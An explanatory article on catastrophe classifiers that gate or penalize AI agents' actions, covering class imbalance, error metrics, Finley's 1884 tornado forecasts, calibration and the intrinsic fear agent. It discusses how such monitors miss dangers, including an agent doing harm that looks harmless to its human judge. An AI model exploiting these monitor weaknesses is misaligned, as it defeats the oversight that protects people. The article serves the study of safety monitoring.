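# Training catastrophe classifiers on few failures: class imbalance, missed dangers and calibration

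## What a catastrophe classifier does and how its errors are counted

A catastrophe classifier is a learned model that scores how likely a situation, or an action that an AI agent is about to take, is to end in disaster. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a simulated robot, a car's driving software or a coding assistant with access to a company's servers. Developers use the score to block dangerous actions or to penalize them while the agent trains. They train the classifier by supervised learning, which means it learns from examples already labeled "dangerous" or "safe". A competent agent seldom fails, so the data may contain only a handful of dangerous examples among thousands or millions of safe ones. This is called class imbalance, and it affects how the model trains, what its score means and which measures of its quality are useful.

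### Catastrophes and their labels

A catastrophe is an outcome so bad that it should not happen even once, such as a car speeding down a residential street and hitting a pedestrian. In one formal model of the problem, an oracle decides which outcomes qualify. The oracle is a judge, such as a quality-assurance analyst, who reads the full record of what the agent observed and did in one run and marks it catastrophic or not. A record should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were ones it could fairly have been expected to handle. The oracle is available during training and can judge invented records as well as real ones. Once the agent is deployed, there is no time for the oracle to check each action, and a single catastrophic record means failure.

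The classifier stands in for the oracle, so it also misses the dangers that the oracle fails to recognize. If a capable agent does something harmful that looks harmless to a human judge, the judge will label it safe and the classifier will learn that label.

In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent may make ordinary mistakes while it learns, but not catastrophic ones, whose consequences are orders of magnitude worse. In one protocol, a program stores every situation and action where a human stepped in, and could then take over the blocking. That works when the list of catastrophes is short. When there are infinitely many, the program needs a learned model to generalise from the stored dangerous actions to new ones.

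Many of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action according to its policy, which is its current rule for choosing actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

A person watching this loop can provide the labels for the classifier. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human oversee an agent playing Atari games for four hours and stop it before catastrophic actions. They trained a supervised model to imitate the human's decisions. A simulator can do the labelling instead if the failure is easy to state. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) counted a failure whenever a simulated car hit a wall or a simulated humanoid's head dropped below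 a fixed height.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, labelled states in hindsight. Whenever their agent reached a catastrophe, which in the Atari games meant losing a life, they labelled the last few states before it dangerous and the earlier states of that run safe. A "dangerous" label therefore means that the state came shortly before a catastrophe, not that anyone judged the state itself. In all these settings a dangerous example is a *positive* and a safe one a *negative*, as in a medical test.

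### Gate and penalty

A gate compares the score with a threshold and blocks the action if the score is higher. The decision depends only on whether the score is above the threshold, so doubling every score and the threshold leaves every decision the same.

A penalty feeds the score into the agent's training. The agent of Lipton and colleagues keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow from each action in each state, and after every step it moves that estimate toward a target:

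y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best total reward the agent expects from there. F(s′) is the score from the danger classifier, which Lipton and colleagues call a fear model, and λ, the fear factor, sets how heavily that score weighs against reward. The size of the score now matters. With λ at 10, a score of 0.5 lowers the target by 5 and a score of 0.01 lowers it by 0.1. Two fear models could rank all states in the same order and still produce very different agents, because the one with inflated scores would make its agent avoid states that are nearly harmless.

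### The four outcomes

Once a gate has a threshold, every action falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Truly dangerous | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
| Truly safe | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier lets through, FN / (TP + FN). Recall is one minus this rate. The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags, FP / (FP + TN). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, TP / (TP + FP).

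Precision depends on the two error rates and also on the base rate, the share of cases in the stream that are truly dangerous. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* with a classifier that has a recall of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 0.4. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, its precision is 0.6. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, and both rates unchanged, its precision drops to 0.33, while its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, stays at 0.6.

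For any base rate the relation is

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. Suppose an agent attempts one dangerous action in every 10,000, and a classifier with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate monitors it. Out of a million actions, 100 are dangerous, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 safe actions, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Precision is therefore 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9 percent.

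Raising recall to 100 percent barely improves precision, which only reaches 1 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, with recall unchanged, raises precision to about 47 percent, because there are then about as many false alarms as dangerous actions.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed a site with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. A detector that caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on only 1 safe record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66 percent. At 1 in 1,000, precision would be about 2 percent, and he argues that everyone would then ignore the alarm. He had no experiments on intrusion alarms, so he relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested to him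 that people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

The percentage of allowed actions that are safe can also make a classifier look more protective than it is. In the example above, this figure is 99.999 percent, but it would be 99.99 percent with no classifier at all. What matters is the 10 misses per million, which this percentage hides.

Estimating a low base rate takes many trials. Uesato and colleagues point out that it takes at least 1/ε trials to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. To show by ordinary testing that its car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, a manufacturer would have to drive it at least 100 million miles.

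### Where the threshold belongs

Whether a precision of 0.9 percent is tolerable depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose an action is dangerous with probability p, that a false alarm costs C_FA and a miss costs C_M, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the action is a mistake only if it was safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Allowing it is a mistake only if it was dangerous, so its expected cost is p × C_M. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_FA, and solving for p gives

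p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) and *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) both derive a threshold this way. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.001, and the gate should block an action that is 99.8 percent likely to be harmless. Elkan compares this to a bank refusing a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

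The formula needs a finite cost for a missed catastrophe, C_M, and the requirement "not even once" does not supply one. As C_M grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero and the gate blocks everything, which is perfectly safe but makes the agent useless. Ferrer advises comparing a system's expected cost with that of the best system that ignores its input and always makes the same decision. A classifier with a higher expected cost than that is not worth keeping. For the gate in the worked example, the two constant decisions are to allow everything and to block everything. Compared with allowing everything, the gate prevents 90 catastrophes per million actions but raises 9,999 false alarms, so it is better only if a miss costs more than about 111 false alarms. Compared with blocking everything, it allows 989,901 more safe actions but misses 10 catastrophes, so it is better only if a miss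 costs less than about 99,000 false alarms. Anyone who runs the gate at that threshold, and is consistent, is therefore treating a miss as between about 111 and 99,000 times as costly as a false alarm.

The p in the derivation is a true probability, but a classifier returns a score. The two are equal only if the score is calibrated, meaning that of all cases with score s, a share s turn out dangerous. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace the idea to weather forecasting and reproduce a table from 1920. In that table, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts that put its chance between 40 and 49 percent. That is 53 percent, so the forecasts were a little too low. Calibration can only be checked over many cases, and scores around 1 in 10,000 require a very large number, since 10,000 such cases should contain about one catastrophe.

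If the scores are off, the cost threshold no longer makes the intended tradeoff, and this can go unnoticed. Suppose every score is 100 times too high, as can easily happen when dangerous examples are far more common in the training data than in the world (a formula called the odds correction can often undo this). A gate set at 0.001 then blocks actions whose real probability of catastrophe is 0.00001, as if a miss were about 100 times worse than anyone had decided. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds fail to guarantee error rates in finite samples when probabilities are overconfident or badly calibrated.

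A gate can avoid this problem. Elkan notes that some classifiers give poor probabilities but still rank examples well, and recommends finding by trial the score that corresponds to the intended probability. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) states that a single fixed decision only requires the classifier to be calibrated at the threshold, because elsewhere only the order of the scores matters. But this trial requires known catastrophes, and Silva Filho and colleagues add that it has to be repeated whenever the costs or the base rate change. The method doesn't work for a penalty, which uses the score at every value.

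### Cross-entropy when danger is rare

Most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each example's true label. According to *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026), this loss often performs poorly under class imbalance, for example in fraud detection and medical applications.

A model can have a low average loss without detecting any danger. If one of 10,000 actions is dangerous, a model could ignore its input and give every action a danger probability of 0.0001. Each of the 9,999 safe actions would add 0.0001 to the loss (in natural logarithms), for a total of 1.0, and the dangerous one would add −ln(0.0001), or 9.2. The total loss would be 10.2 and the average 0.001, almost 700 times lower than the 0.69 average of a model that always answered 0.5. At any threshold above 0.0001, the first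 model would flag nothing, yet it would be right about 9,999 of the 10,000 actions. In 1884, the same kind of high accuracy made a set of tornado forecasts look better than they were.

The model is even calibrated, because it gives every action a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous and 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous. But it cannot tell dangerous actions from safe ones, and calibration does not measure that ability.

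A model might narrow the danger down to 21 actions, giving each a probability of 1/21 and the rest zero. It would be much more useful as a gate, since a human could check 21 actions by hand. Its average loss is 0.0004, against 0.001 for a model that always answers with the base rate and never flags anything, and the two are hard to tell apart on a training chart that starts near 0.69. Ferrer's remedy is to divide a model's cross-entropy by that of the best model that ignores its input, which is the base-rate model. On that scale the base-rate model gets exactly 1, and the model with 21 suspects gets 0.39.

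## Finley's tornado forecasts: how accuracy hides missed catastrophes

From March to May 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps tried to forecast tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He worked from the morning and afternoon weather maps and noted, for each district, whether the coming hours were favourable or unfavourable for a tornado. As Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996), Finley published his results that July and reported that over 95 percent of the forecasts had been correct. Murphy pools Finley's monthly counts into one table:

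| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times (28 "tornado" forecasts and 2,680 "no tornado" forecasts), or 96.6 percent of the time. A forecaster who always wrote "no tornado" would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 percent. Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox.

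A forecaster who always predicted "no tornado" would have missed all 51 tornadoes. Finley missed 23, a false-negative rate of 45 percent. A tornado followed 28 percent of his tornado forecasts, compared with a base rate of 1.8 percent, so his warnings were informative. His accuracy is still lower than that of the forecaster who always predicted "no tornado", because each of his 72 false alarms counts as much as a missed tornado.

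Finley's 8-hour forecasts were slightly more accurate in May than in April, even though he missed twice as many tornadoes. They were 98.2 percent correct in April, when he missed 3 of 14 tornadoes, and 98.6 percent correct in May, when he missed 6 of 14.

The labels were also imperfect. Finley counted a tornado only if the funnel cloud passed clearly within the district during the forecast period, and he admitted that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the territory. A tornado that nobody reported went into the table as a quiet period. Some of the 2,680 "no tornado" forecasts scored as correct may therefore have been misses, and some of the false alarms may have been hits.

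### Gilbert's and Peirce's scores

Within two months the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal. He pointed out the 98.2 percent and called it a "serious fallacy" to assume that tornadoes and quiet weather are equally hard to forecast. He proposed leaving the quiet cases out:

ratio of verification = TP / (TP + FP + FN) = 28 / 123 = 0.228

Meteorologists have since reinvented this measure at least twice, as the threat score and as the critical success index. Gilbert thought it was inadequate because it depends on how common the event is, so he also subtracted the hits a forecaster would get by luck. Someone who issued 100 tornado forecasts at random would get 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits on average.

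ratio of success = (TP − 1.8) / (TP + FP + FN − 1.8) = 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.216

On this scale, a forecaster who never warns scores 0. A high score requires few errors of either kind relative to the hits, and a miss lowers the score exactly as much as a false alarm. If Finley had made 23 false alarms and 72 misses, instead of 72 false alarms and 23 misses, he would have foreseen 28 tornadoes out of 100. His score would still have been 0.216, although his false-negative rate would have risen from 45 to 72 percent.

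The philosopher C. S. Peirce published a different answer in November 1884. He imagined that an infallible forecaster made a fraction i of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random made the rest. The infallible part adds i to the recall and nothing to the false-positive rate, and the guesses add the same amount to both. Subtracting one rate from the other therefore leaves i:

Peirce's score = recall − false-positive rate = 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

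Peirce's score is 0 for a forecaster who never warns and also for one who always warns. A miss lowers the score by 1/51 and a false alarm lowers it by 1/2,752, so a miss counts 54 times as much. That ratio depends only on how rare the event is, regardless of how much damage each error does. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, a miss counts 9,999 times as much as a false alarm.

The same catastrophe classifier can do well on one score and badly on another. The gate from the earlier worked example, with 90 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate, gets 0.89 on Peirce's score but only 0.009 on Gilbert's ratio of success, because of its 9,999 false alarms. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that Peirce's score is the only one in the literature that meets their three requirements for judging forecasts of rare and severe events. However, CAWCR's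 *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, notes that the score tends toward recall alone when events are rare. If 1 in 10,000 actions is catastrophic, an extra 10,000 false alarms per million actions lower the score by only 0.01. Peirce's score therefore suits someone who mainly wants to avoid misses, but it barely penalizes a gate with so many false alarms that its users switch it off.

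Others in the debate doubted that a single number could measure how good the forecasts were. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed two scores, then wrote in 1888 that correcting Finley's percentage for chance only made its worthlessness less apparent. The climatologist Wladimir Köppen preferred to list how often each outcome followed each kind of forecast. In Finley's case, a tornado followed 28 percent of the "tornado" forecasts and 0.9 percent of the others.

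### ROC area and precision-recall area

Finley's forecasts were yes or no, but a classifier returns a score, and each threshold on that score produces a different table of errors. Developers often want one number that covers all thresholds, and they usually use the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A perfect classifier gets 1 and a guessing one gets 0.5.

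The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. The area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A classifier that guesses at random gets an area equal to the base rate, so for a base rate of 1 in 10,000 that area is 0.0001.

The two areas can give very different impressions of the same classifier. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated a classifier they labelled "excellent", whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for negatives and 3 for positives. Its ROC area is 0.98 at any base rate.

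Suppose this classifier monitors a million actions, 100 of them dangerous. Catching 90 of the 100 requires a threshold of about 1.72, and 4.3 percent of the safe actions score higher than that. The result is about 42,900 false alarms, so precision is 0.2 percent and a reviewer would read 477 flagged actions for every dangerous one. If half of the actions were dangerous, the same threshold would give a precision of 95 percent. At 1 in 10,000, the area under the precision-recall curve is only about 0.15. A threshold high enough for half of the warnings to be right would miss 89 of the 100 dangerous actions.

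Saito and Rehmsmeier found something similar with real data when they tested five programs that search for microRNA genes (genes for a kind of small regulatory RNA) on 111 positives and 13,444 negatives from a worm's genome. RNAmicro had the best ROC area, 0.886, but a precision-recall area of 0.054, while MiRFinder had the best precision-recall area, 0.106, with a ROC area of 0.772.

### The dispute over the precision-recall area

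Saito and Rehmsmeier concluded that precision-recall plots are the most informative plots for imbalanced data. Many researchers now use the area under the precision-recall curve as the default metric when positives are rare. For example, *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for imbalanced classification, cites Saito and Rehmsmeier for the claim that this area is more informative than the area under the ROC curve.

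Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that class imbalance does not distort the ROC curve. They simulated three classifiers of different skill on 10,000 cases, with positives making up 1%, 10% and 50% of the cases. Each classifier's area under the ROC curve stayed the same, while its area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. Anyone who knows the base rate can work out the precision from a point on the ROC curve. Subtracting the precision-recall area expected from random guessing, or dividing by it, did not remove the effect of the base rate. Developers often add extra dangerous examples to the test sets for catastrophe classifiers, and a precision-recall area measured on such a set does not carry over to real use.

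McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to preferring the precision-recall area by default when classes are imbalanced. They prove that the ROC area weights all false positives equally, while the precision-recall area divides the false-positive rate at each threshold by the share of all cases that score above it. Errors near the top of the ranking therefore count for much more in the precision-recall area.

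Suppose a classifier ranks ten actions from most to least dangerous, and the two dangerous ones are in second and ninth place. Its ROC area is 0.5 and its precision-recall area (computed as average precision) is 0.36. Moving the higher-ranked dangerous action from second to first place raises the ROC area to 0.56 and the precision-recall area to 0.61. Moving the other from ninth to eighth place also raises the ROC area to 0.56, but raises the precision-recall area only to 0.375. A gate that must catch both dangerous actions benefits only from the second change, which cuts its false alarms from seven to six.

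For this reason McDermott and colleagues recommend the ROC area where misses are the worse error, as in cancer screening, and the precision-recall area where false positives are worse, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the precision-recall area favours improvements in groups with a higher base rate, so a developer who uses it to select models may neglect the rarer kinds of failure. Their tests on four public datasets gave mixed results where the groups had similar base rates and clearer results where the base rates differed more.

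They also searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve was better under class imbalance. Of these, 167 cited no source for the claim, and 135 cited only papers that do not make it. The source cited most often recommended the curve, not the area under it.

Their argument about misses is convincing, but the ROC area is still a poor measure for a gate at 1 in 10,000. Much of that area comes from false-positive rates of 10 percent and more, which would mean at least 100,000 false alarms per million actions. Richardson and colleagues partly address this by computing the area only up to a stated false-positive rate. They used 10 percent, but a gate would need a much lower limit.

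Work from 2026 continues to criticise the ROC area. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026), in *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, compared measures on credit-card fraud, yeast protein and ozone data, where between 0.17 and 2.9 percent of cases were positive. They advise against using the ROC area as the main measure and prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, and the F2 score, 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP). Finley's forecasts have a Matthews correlation of 0.38 and an F2 score of 0.46. Murphy shows that one of Doolittle's scores from 1885 is the square of the Matthews correlation. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, also find the ROC area insufficient for imbalanced clinical data and call for separate results for each class.

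These replacements also have problems. The F2 score gives a miss four times the weight of a false alarm, which is far too little if the miss is a catastrophe. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) reports that the Matthews coefficient, the F1 score and balanced accuracy become unstable when positives are extremely rare. Balanced accuracy is Peirce's score rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so this criticism applies to his score too. Under the 2025 framework, an institution instead states its relative tolerance for misses and false alarms as a separate number.

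### What to report instead

For a gate, the most useful figure is the false-negative rate at a stated false-positive rate. The operator chooses the false-positive rate first, from the number of false alarms that users or reviewers can handle. For the "excellent" classifier above, with its ROC area of 0.98, a million actions and 100 dangerous ones, the results are:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Dangerous actions missed | Precision |
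|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 25 of 100 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 54 of 100 | 4.4% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 76 of 100 | 19% |

If reviewers can handle only 100 false alarms per million actions, this classifier misses three quarters of the dangers. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) similarly measures recall under a cap on the share of flags that are false, rather than either area under the curve, because its setting requires a limit on false detections. Recall under that cap depends on the test set's base rate, whereas recall at a fixed false-positive rate carries over to other base rates as long as the kinds of dangerous and safe cases don't change.

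*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues against relying on a fixed threshold and recommends evaluating classifiers across many thresholds and base rates, with measures such as cross-entropy or the Brier score (the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome). That is good advice for a classifier whose score serves as a penalty, or whose threshold may still change. Once a classifier used as a gate has a fixed threshold, only the errors at that threshold affect its users.

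Rates should be reported with the raw counts, because the false-negative rate is calculated from the dangerous examples alone. Finley missed 23 of 51 tornadoes, a rate of 45 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 32 to 59 percent. If he had missed 5 of 11, the rate would still be 45 percent, but the interval would be about 21 to 72 percent. His 2,752 cases without a tornado do not narrow the interval. Because Finley published his counts, Gilbert and Peirce could re-score his forecasts within months without collecting new observations.

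## The intrinsic fear agent: what balanced training does to danger probabilities

Developers who have few dangerous examples often rebalance the training data, usually by resampling, which means repeating dangerous examples or dropping safe ones until both kinds appear equally often. Because half of the training cases are then dangerous, the classifier's scores are too high for real use, where danger is rarer. Developers can correct for this in a gate by moving its threshold, but a penalty depends on the size of the score, so inflated scores make the penalty too large.

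The fear model described earlier is trained this way. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposed it, and a 2018 revision under a slightly shorter title added an analysis of what happens when the model makes mistakes.

### Why the agent forgets catastrophes

Their agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values and trains on random samples of past experiences from a replay buffer. Unlike a table with one entry per state, the network shares its parameters among all states, so training on some states changes its estimates for others. Once the agent learns to avoid the cliff, cliff edges become rare in its training data, its estimates for them drift, and it eventually walks off again. Lipton and colleagues call this cycle the Sisyphean curse.

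The intrinsic fear paper illustrates this with a small game, Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right each turn, with some random noise. The reward each turn equals the position, but a player who goes past either end falls off, a catastrophe that ends the game. The best policy is to go right below a certain position and left above it. A DQN quickly found something close to this policy. With more training, it alternated between that policy and one that always went right, and its catastrophe rate settled at a constant level.

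### The algorithm

The remedy is the fear model, a second network that the program trains alongside the Q-network. Training goes as follows.

1. The agent makes a move and stores it in the replay buffer.
2. If the move ends in a catastrophe, the program labels the run in hindsight, as described earlier, and copies the dangerous states into a danger buffer and the safe ones into a safe buffer. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius.
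3. The program trains the Q-network on a batch from the replay buffer, using the target y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′) introduced earlier. If the move ended the game, the target is r − λ.
4. It then trains the fear model on a small batch, half from the danger buffer (label 1) and half from the safe buffer (label 0).
5. The fear factor λ starts at 0 and rises to its full value over a set number of moves, which made training more stable.

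The danger buffer keeps the fear model from forgetting dangerous states the way the Q-network did. Half of every batch consists of states that came just before a catastrophe, however rarely the agent still fails. If the program sampled states in their natural proportions, these would gradually disappear from the fear model's training data, as they did from the Q-network's.

The radius also sets how rare the positives are. With a radius of 20 and one catastrophe every 20,000 moves, 20 states in 20,000 are labeled dangerous, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. If the agent improves to one catastrophe every 200,000 moves, the base rate falls to 1 in 10,000, but dangerous states still make up half of each batch.

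### Results on the toy tasks and the Atari games

On Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

Their second task was Cart-Pole, in which the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart and earns 1 point per step. An ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 catastrophes. With a short fear radius, some agents survived for millions of steps with only a few hundred catastrophes, and others did badly. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave scores above 0.5 for exactly the five moves before a failure, when it was too late to recover. In the more successful runs, it often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Lipton and colleagues suspect that these intermediate scores gave the Q-network a richer signal, and they widened the radius to 20.

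They also tried methods that replay failures to the Q-network more often, without a fear model. These did no better than the ordinary DQN.

The experiments on the Atari games Seaquest, Asteroids and Freeway used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. The agents with fear models earned more reward on all three games. On Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a busy road, an ordinary DQN exploring at random earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model improved rapidly. On Seaquest the two agents had similar catastrophe rates. The agent with a fear model had fewer catastrophes at first, then switched to a strategy that earned more points but led to more catastrophes.

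These experiments show that a separate fear model helps, at least on small problems. They do not show that half-and-half batches are the best way to train it, because Lipton and colleagues did not test other proportions.

### The odds correction

Bayes' rule shows what half-and-half batches do to the score. Write the odds of danger in state x as the probability that it is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe. Then

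odds of danger given x = (P(x | dangerous) / P(x | safe)) × (b / (1 − b))

where b is the base rate. The first factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often x turns up among dangerous states than among safe ones. Resampling leaves it alone, because repeating dangerous examples at random does not change what they look like. Only the second factor changes.

Let s be the score of a well-trained classifier whose training data had base rate b_t, and let p be the true probability at base rate b. Both satisfy the equation with the same likelihood ratio. Dividing one by the other removes it:

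p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × [b / (1 − b)] / [b_t / (1 − b_t)]

This is the odds correction. Elkan derived an equivalent formula in his 2001 paper on cost-sensitive learning. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the same correction for any number of classes and a procedure for estimating the new base rate from unlabelled data. The procedure starts from a guess at the base rate, corrects all the scores with it, takes the average corrected score as the next guess and repeats until the guess stops changing.

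For the fear model, b_t is 0.5, so the last denominator is 1 and the true odds are the score's odds times b / (1 − b). Suppose 1 state in 1,000 is dangerous and the fear model returns 0.9. The score's odds are 9, the true odds are 9 / 999, and the true probability is about 0.9 percent. The penalty λ · F is then about 100 times as large as it would be with the true probability.

The correction requires that dangerous states have the same distribution in training as in use, and that safe states do too. This is less likely to hold for a learning agent, because as its policy changes it meets different safe states and fails in different ways, while the buffers still hold states from its earlier policies.

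### When the fear factor absorbs the error

A developer can lower λ if the agent is too timid, but this can't exactly correct for the inflated scores, because the inflation varies with the score. Dividing λ by 100 would be an exact fix only if every score were 100 times too high. The following figures show how the inflation varies at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

| True probability of danger | Fear score after half-and-half training | Inflation |
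|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0099 | 989 times |
| 0.01% | 0.091 | 908 times |
| 0.1% | 0.50 | 500 times |
| 1% | 0.91 | 91 times |
| 10% | 0.991 | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 0.999 | 2 times |

Balanced training inflates true probabilities well below 0.1 percent by a nearly constant factor, which a smaller λ can offset. At higher probabilities, the score levels off, so the agent receives almost the same penalty for a 10 percent chance of disaster as for a 50 percent chance. Whatever the value of λ, the agent would rather enter one state with a 50 percent chance, at a penalty of 0.999λ, than three states with a 0.1 percent chance each, at a total penalty of 1.5λ.

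Whether the inflation matters also depends on whether dangerous and safe states look alike, how the score is used, and how λ is tuned. If dangerous and safe states never look alike, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1 and the correction leaves them unchanged. Labelling by radius makes this unlikely, since the same position can come shortly before a fall in one run and pass without harm in another. The correction keeps states in the same order, so a gate only needs a converted threshold. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a threshold of 0.001 on the true probability becomes 0.5 on the fear score. Finally, a developer who tunes λ by trial tunes it for the current base rate. A score of 0.9 means a true probability of 8.3 percent when 1 state in 100 is dangerous and 0.09 percent when 1 in 10,000 is, so as the agent gets safer, the same penalty applies to smaller probabilities of danger.

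In Adventure Seeker, λ is 40 and the reward is at most 1 per turn, so any fear score above 0.025 brings a penalty larger than the reward for a turn. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, balanced training would give a state with a true danger probability of 0.1 percent a score of 0.5. The penalty would then be 20 points, compared with 0.04 if the fear model were calibrated. The agent still did well, since it can easily stay away from the edges of the hill. The same penalties could stop a car from moving at all if it has to pass pedestrians to get anywhere.

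Inflated scores can also help. The scores of 0.1 to 0.5 in the successful Cart-Pole runs would correspond to true probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1 percent at a base rate of 1 in 1,000. If the scores were calibrated and λ stayed the same, the early warning that Lipton and colleagues credit for the success of those runs would almost disappear. A much larger λ could restore it, but would also put enormous penalties on states close to a fall.

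A later fear-based agent, described in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025), needs no dangerous experiences of its own. The researchers gave it a small set of example sequences, which play the role of a parent's warnings, and penalized it when its recent states resembled them. They tested it in a simulated street scene where death gives the agent no feedback. By changing the threshold at which the fear response sets in, they produced a range of behaviours that they compare to anxiety disorders. The fear score measures similarity to a remembered example, not the probability of death, so it has no base rate to correct for and the developer has to set the strength of the fear by trial and error.

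### The claim of robustness to classification error

Lipton and colleagues first proved that a somewhat wrong fear model does the agent no damage in an ideal case. If the fear model gives zero to every state outside the danger zone, and the best policy never enters that zone, the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged. The 2018 revision allows the best policy to enter the danger zone on a small share ε of its moves, and shows that the agent then loses at most λε in average reward per move.

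Let π* be the best policy under the original reward and π̃ the best policy under the penalized reward. The penalty lowers the reward of π* by at most λε per move. π̃ does at least as well as π* under the penalized reward, and removing the penalty cannot lower the reward of π̃. So π̃ earns at least the reward of π* minus λε per move under the original reward.

The same argument works for any fear model with scores between 0 and 1 if ε is the average fear score on the states that π* visits, so inflated scores directly weaken the guarantee. After half-and-half training at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a state with a true danger of 1 in 19,000 gets a score of 0.05. If scores along the best path average 0.05 and λ is 40, the guarantee allows a loss of 2 points per move, although the reward for a move is never more than 1.

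A second theorem in the revision covers a learned fear model that differs from the true one. It bounds the lost reward using the model's average error on the states the policy visits, and an appendix adds a term for changes in which states the policy visits. The fear model's training loss does not measure this average, because half of each batch comes from the danger buffer. A fear model that misclassifies 5 percent of a balanced batch could be wrong on anywhere from 0 to 10 percent of safe states, and safe states make up nearly all of what the policy visits. If a state's danger is truly uncertain, more data does not correct its inflated score, because even a perfectly trained model would learn it.

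The average error can also be low when the fear model misses dangerous states. If 1 visited state in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that scores every state 0 has an average error of 0.1 percent. A model that catches every dangerous state but wrongly scores 1 percent of safe states as 1 has an average error of about 1 percent, ten times as high. The theorem supports a claim of robustness only for the agent's reward. The number of catastrophes can stay high while the reward is fine, as it did on Seaquest.

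### Blind-spot models: resampling, then moving the threshold

Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, also balanced their training data, but then adjusted the threshold to compensate. They studied agents that learn in a simulator that lacks some feature of the real world. For example, an agent trained in a driving simulator without ambulances might see an ambulance as just another large white vehicle and keep driving. A blind spot is a simulator state in which the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent. The classifier predicts these states so that the agent can ask for help.

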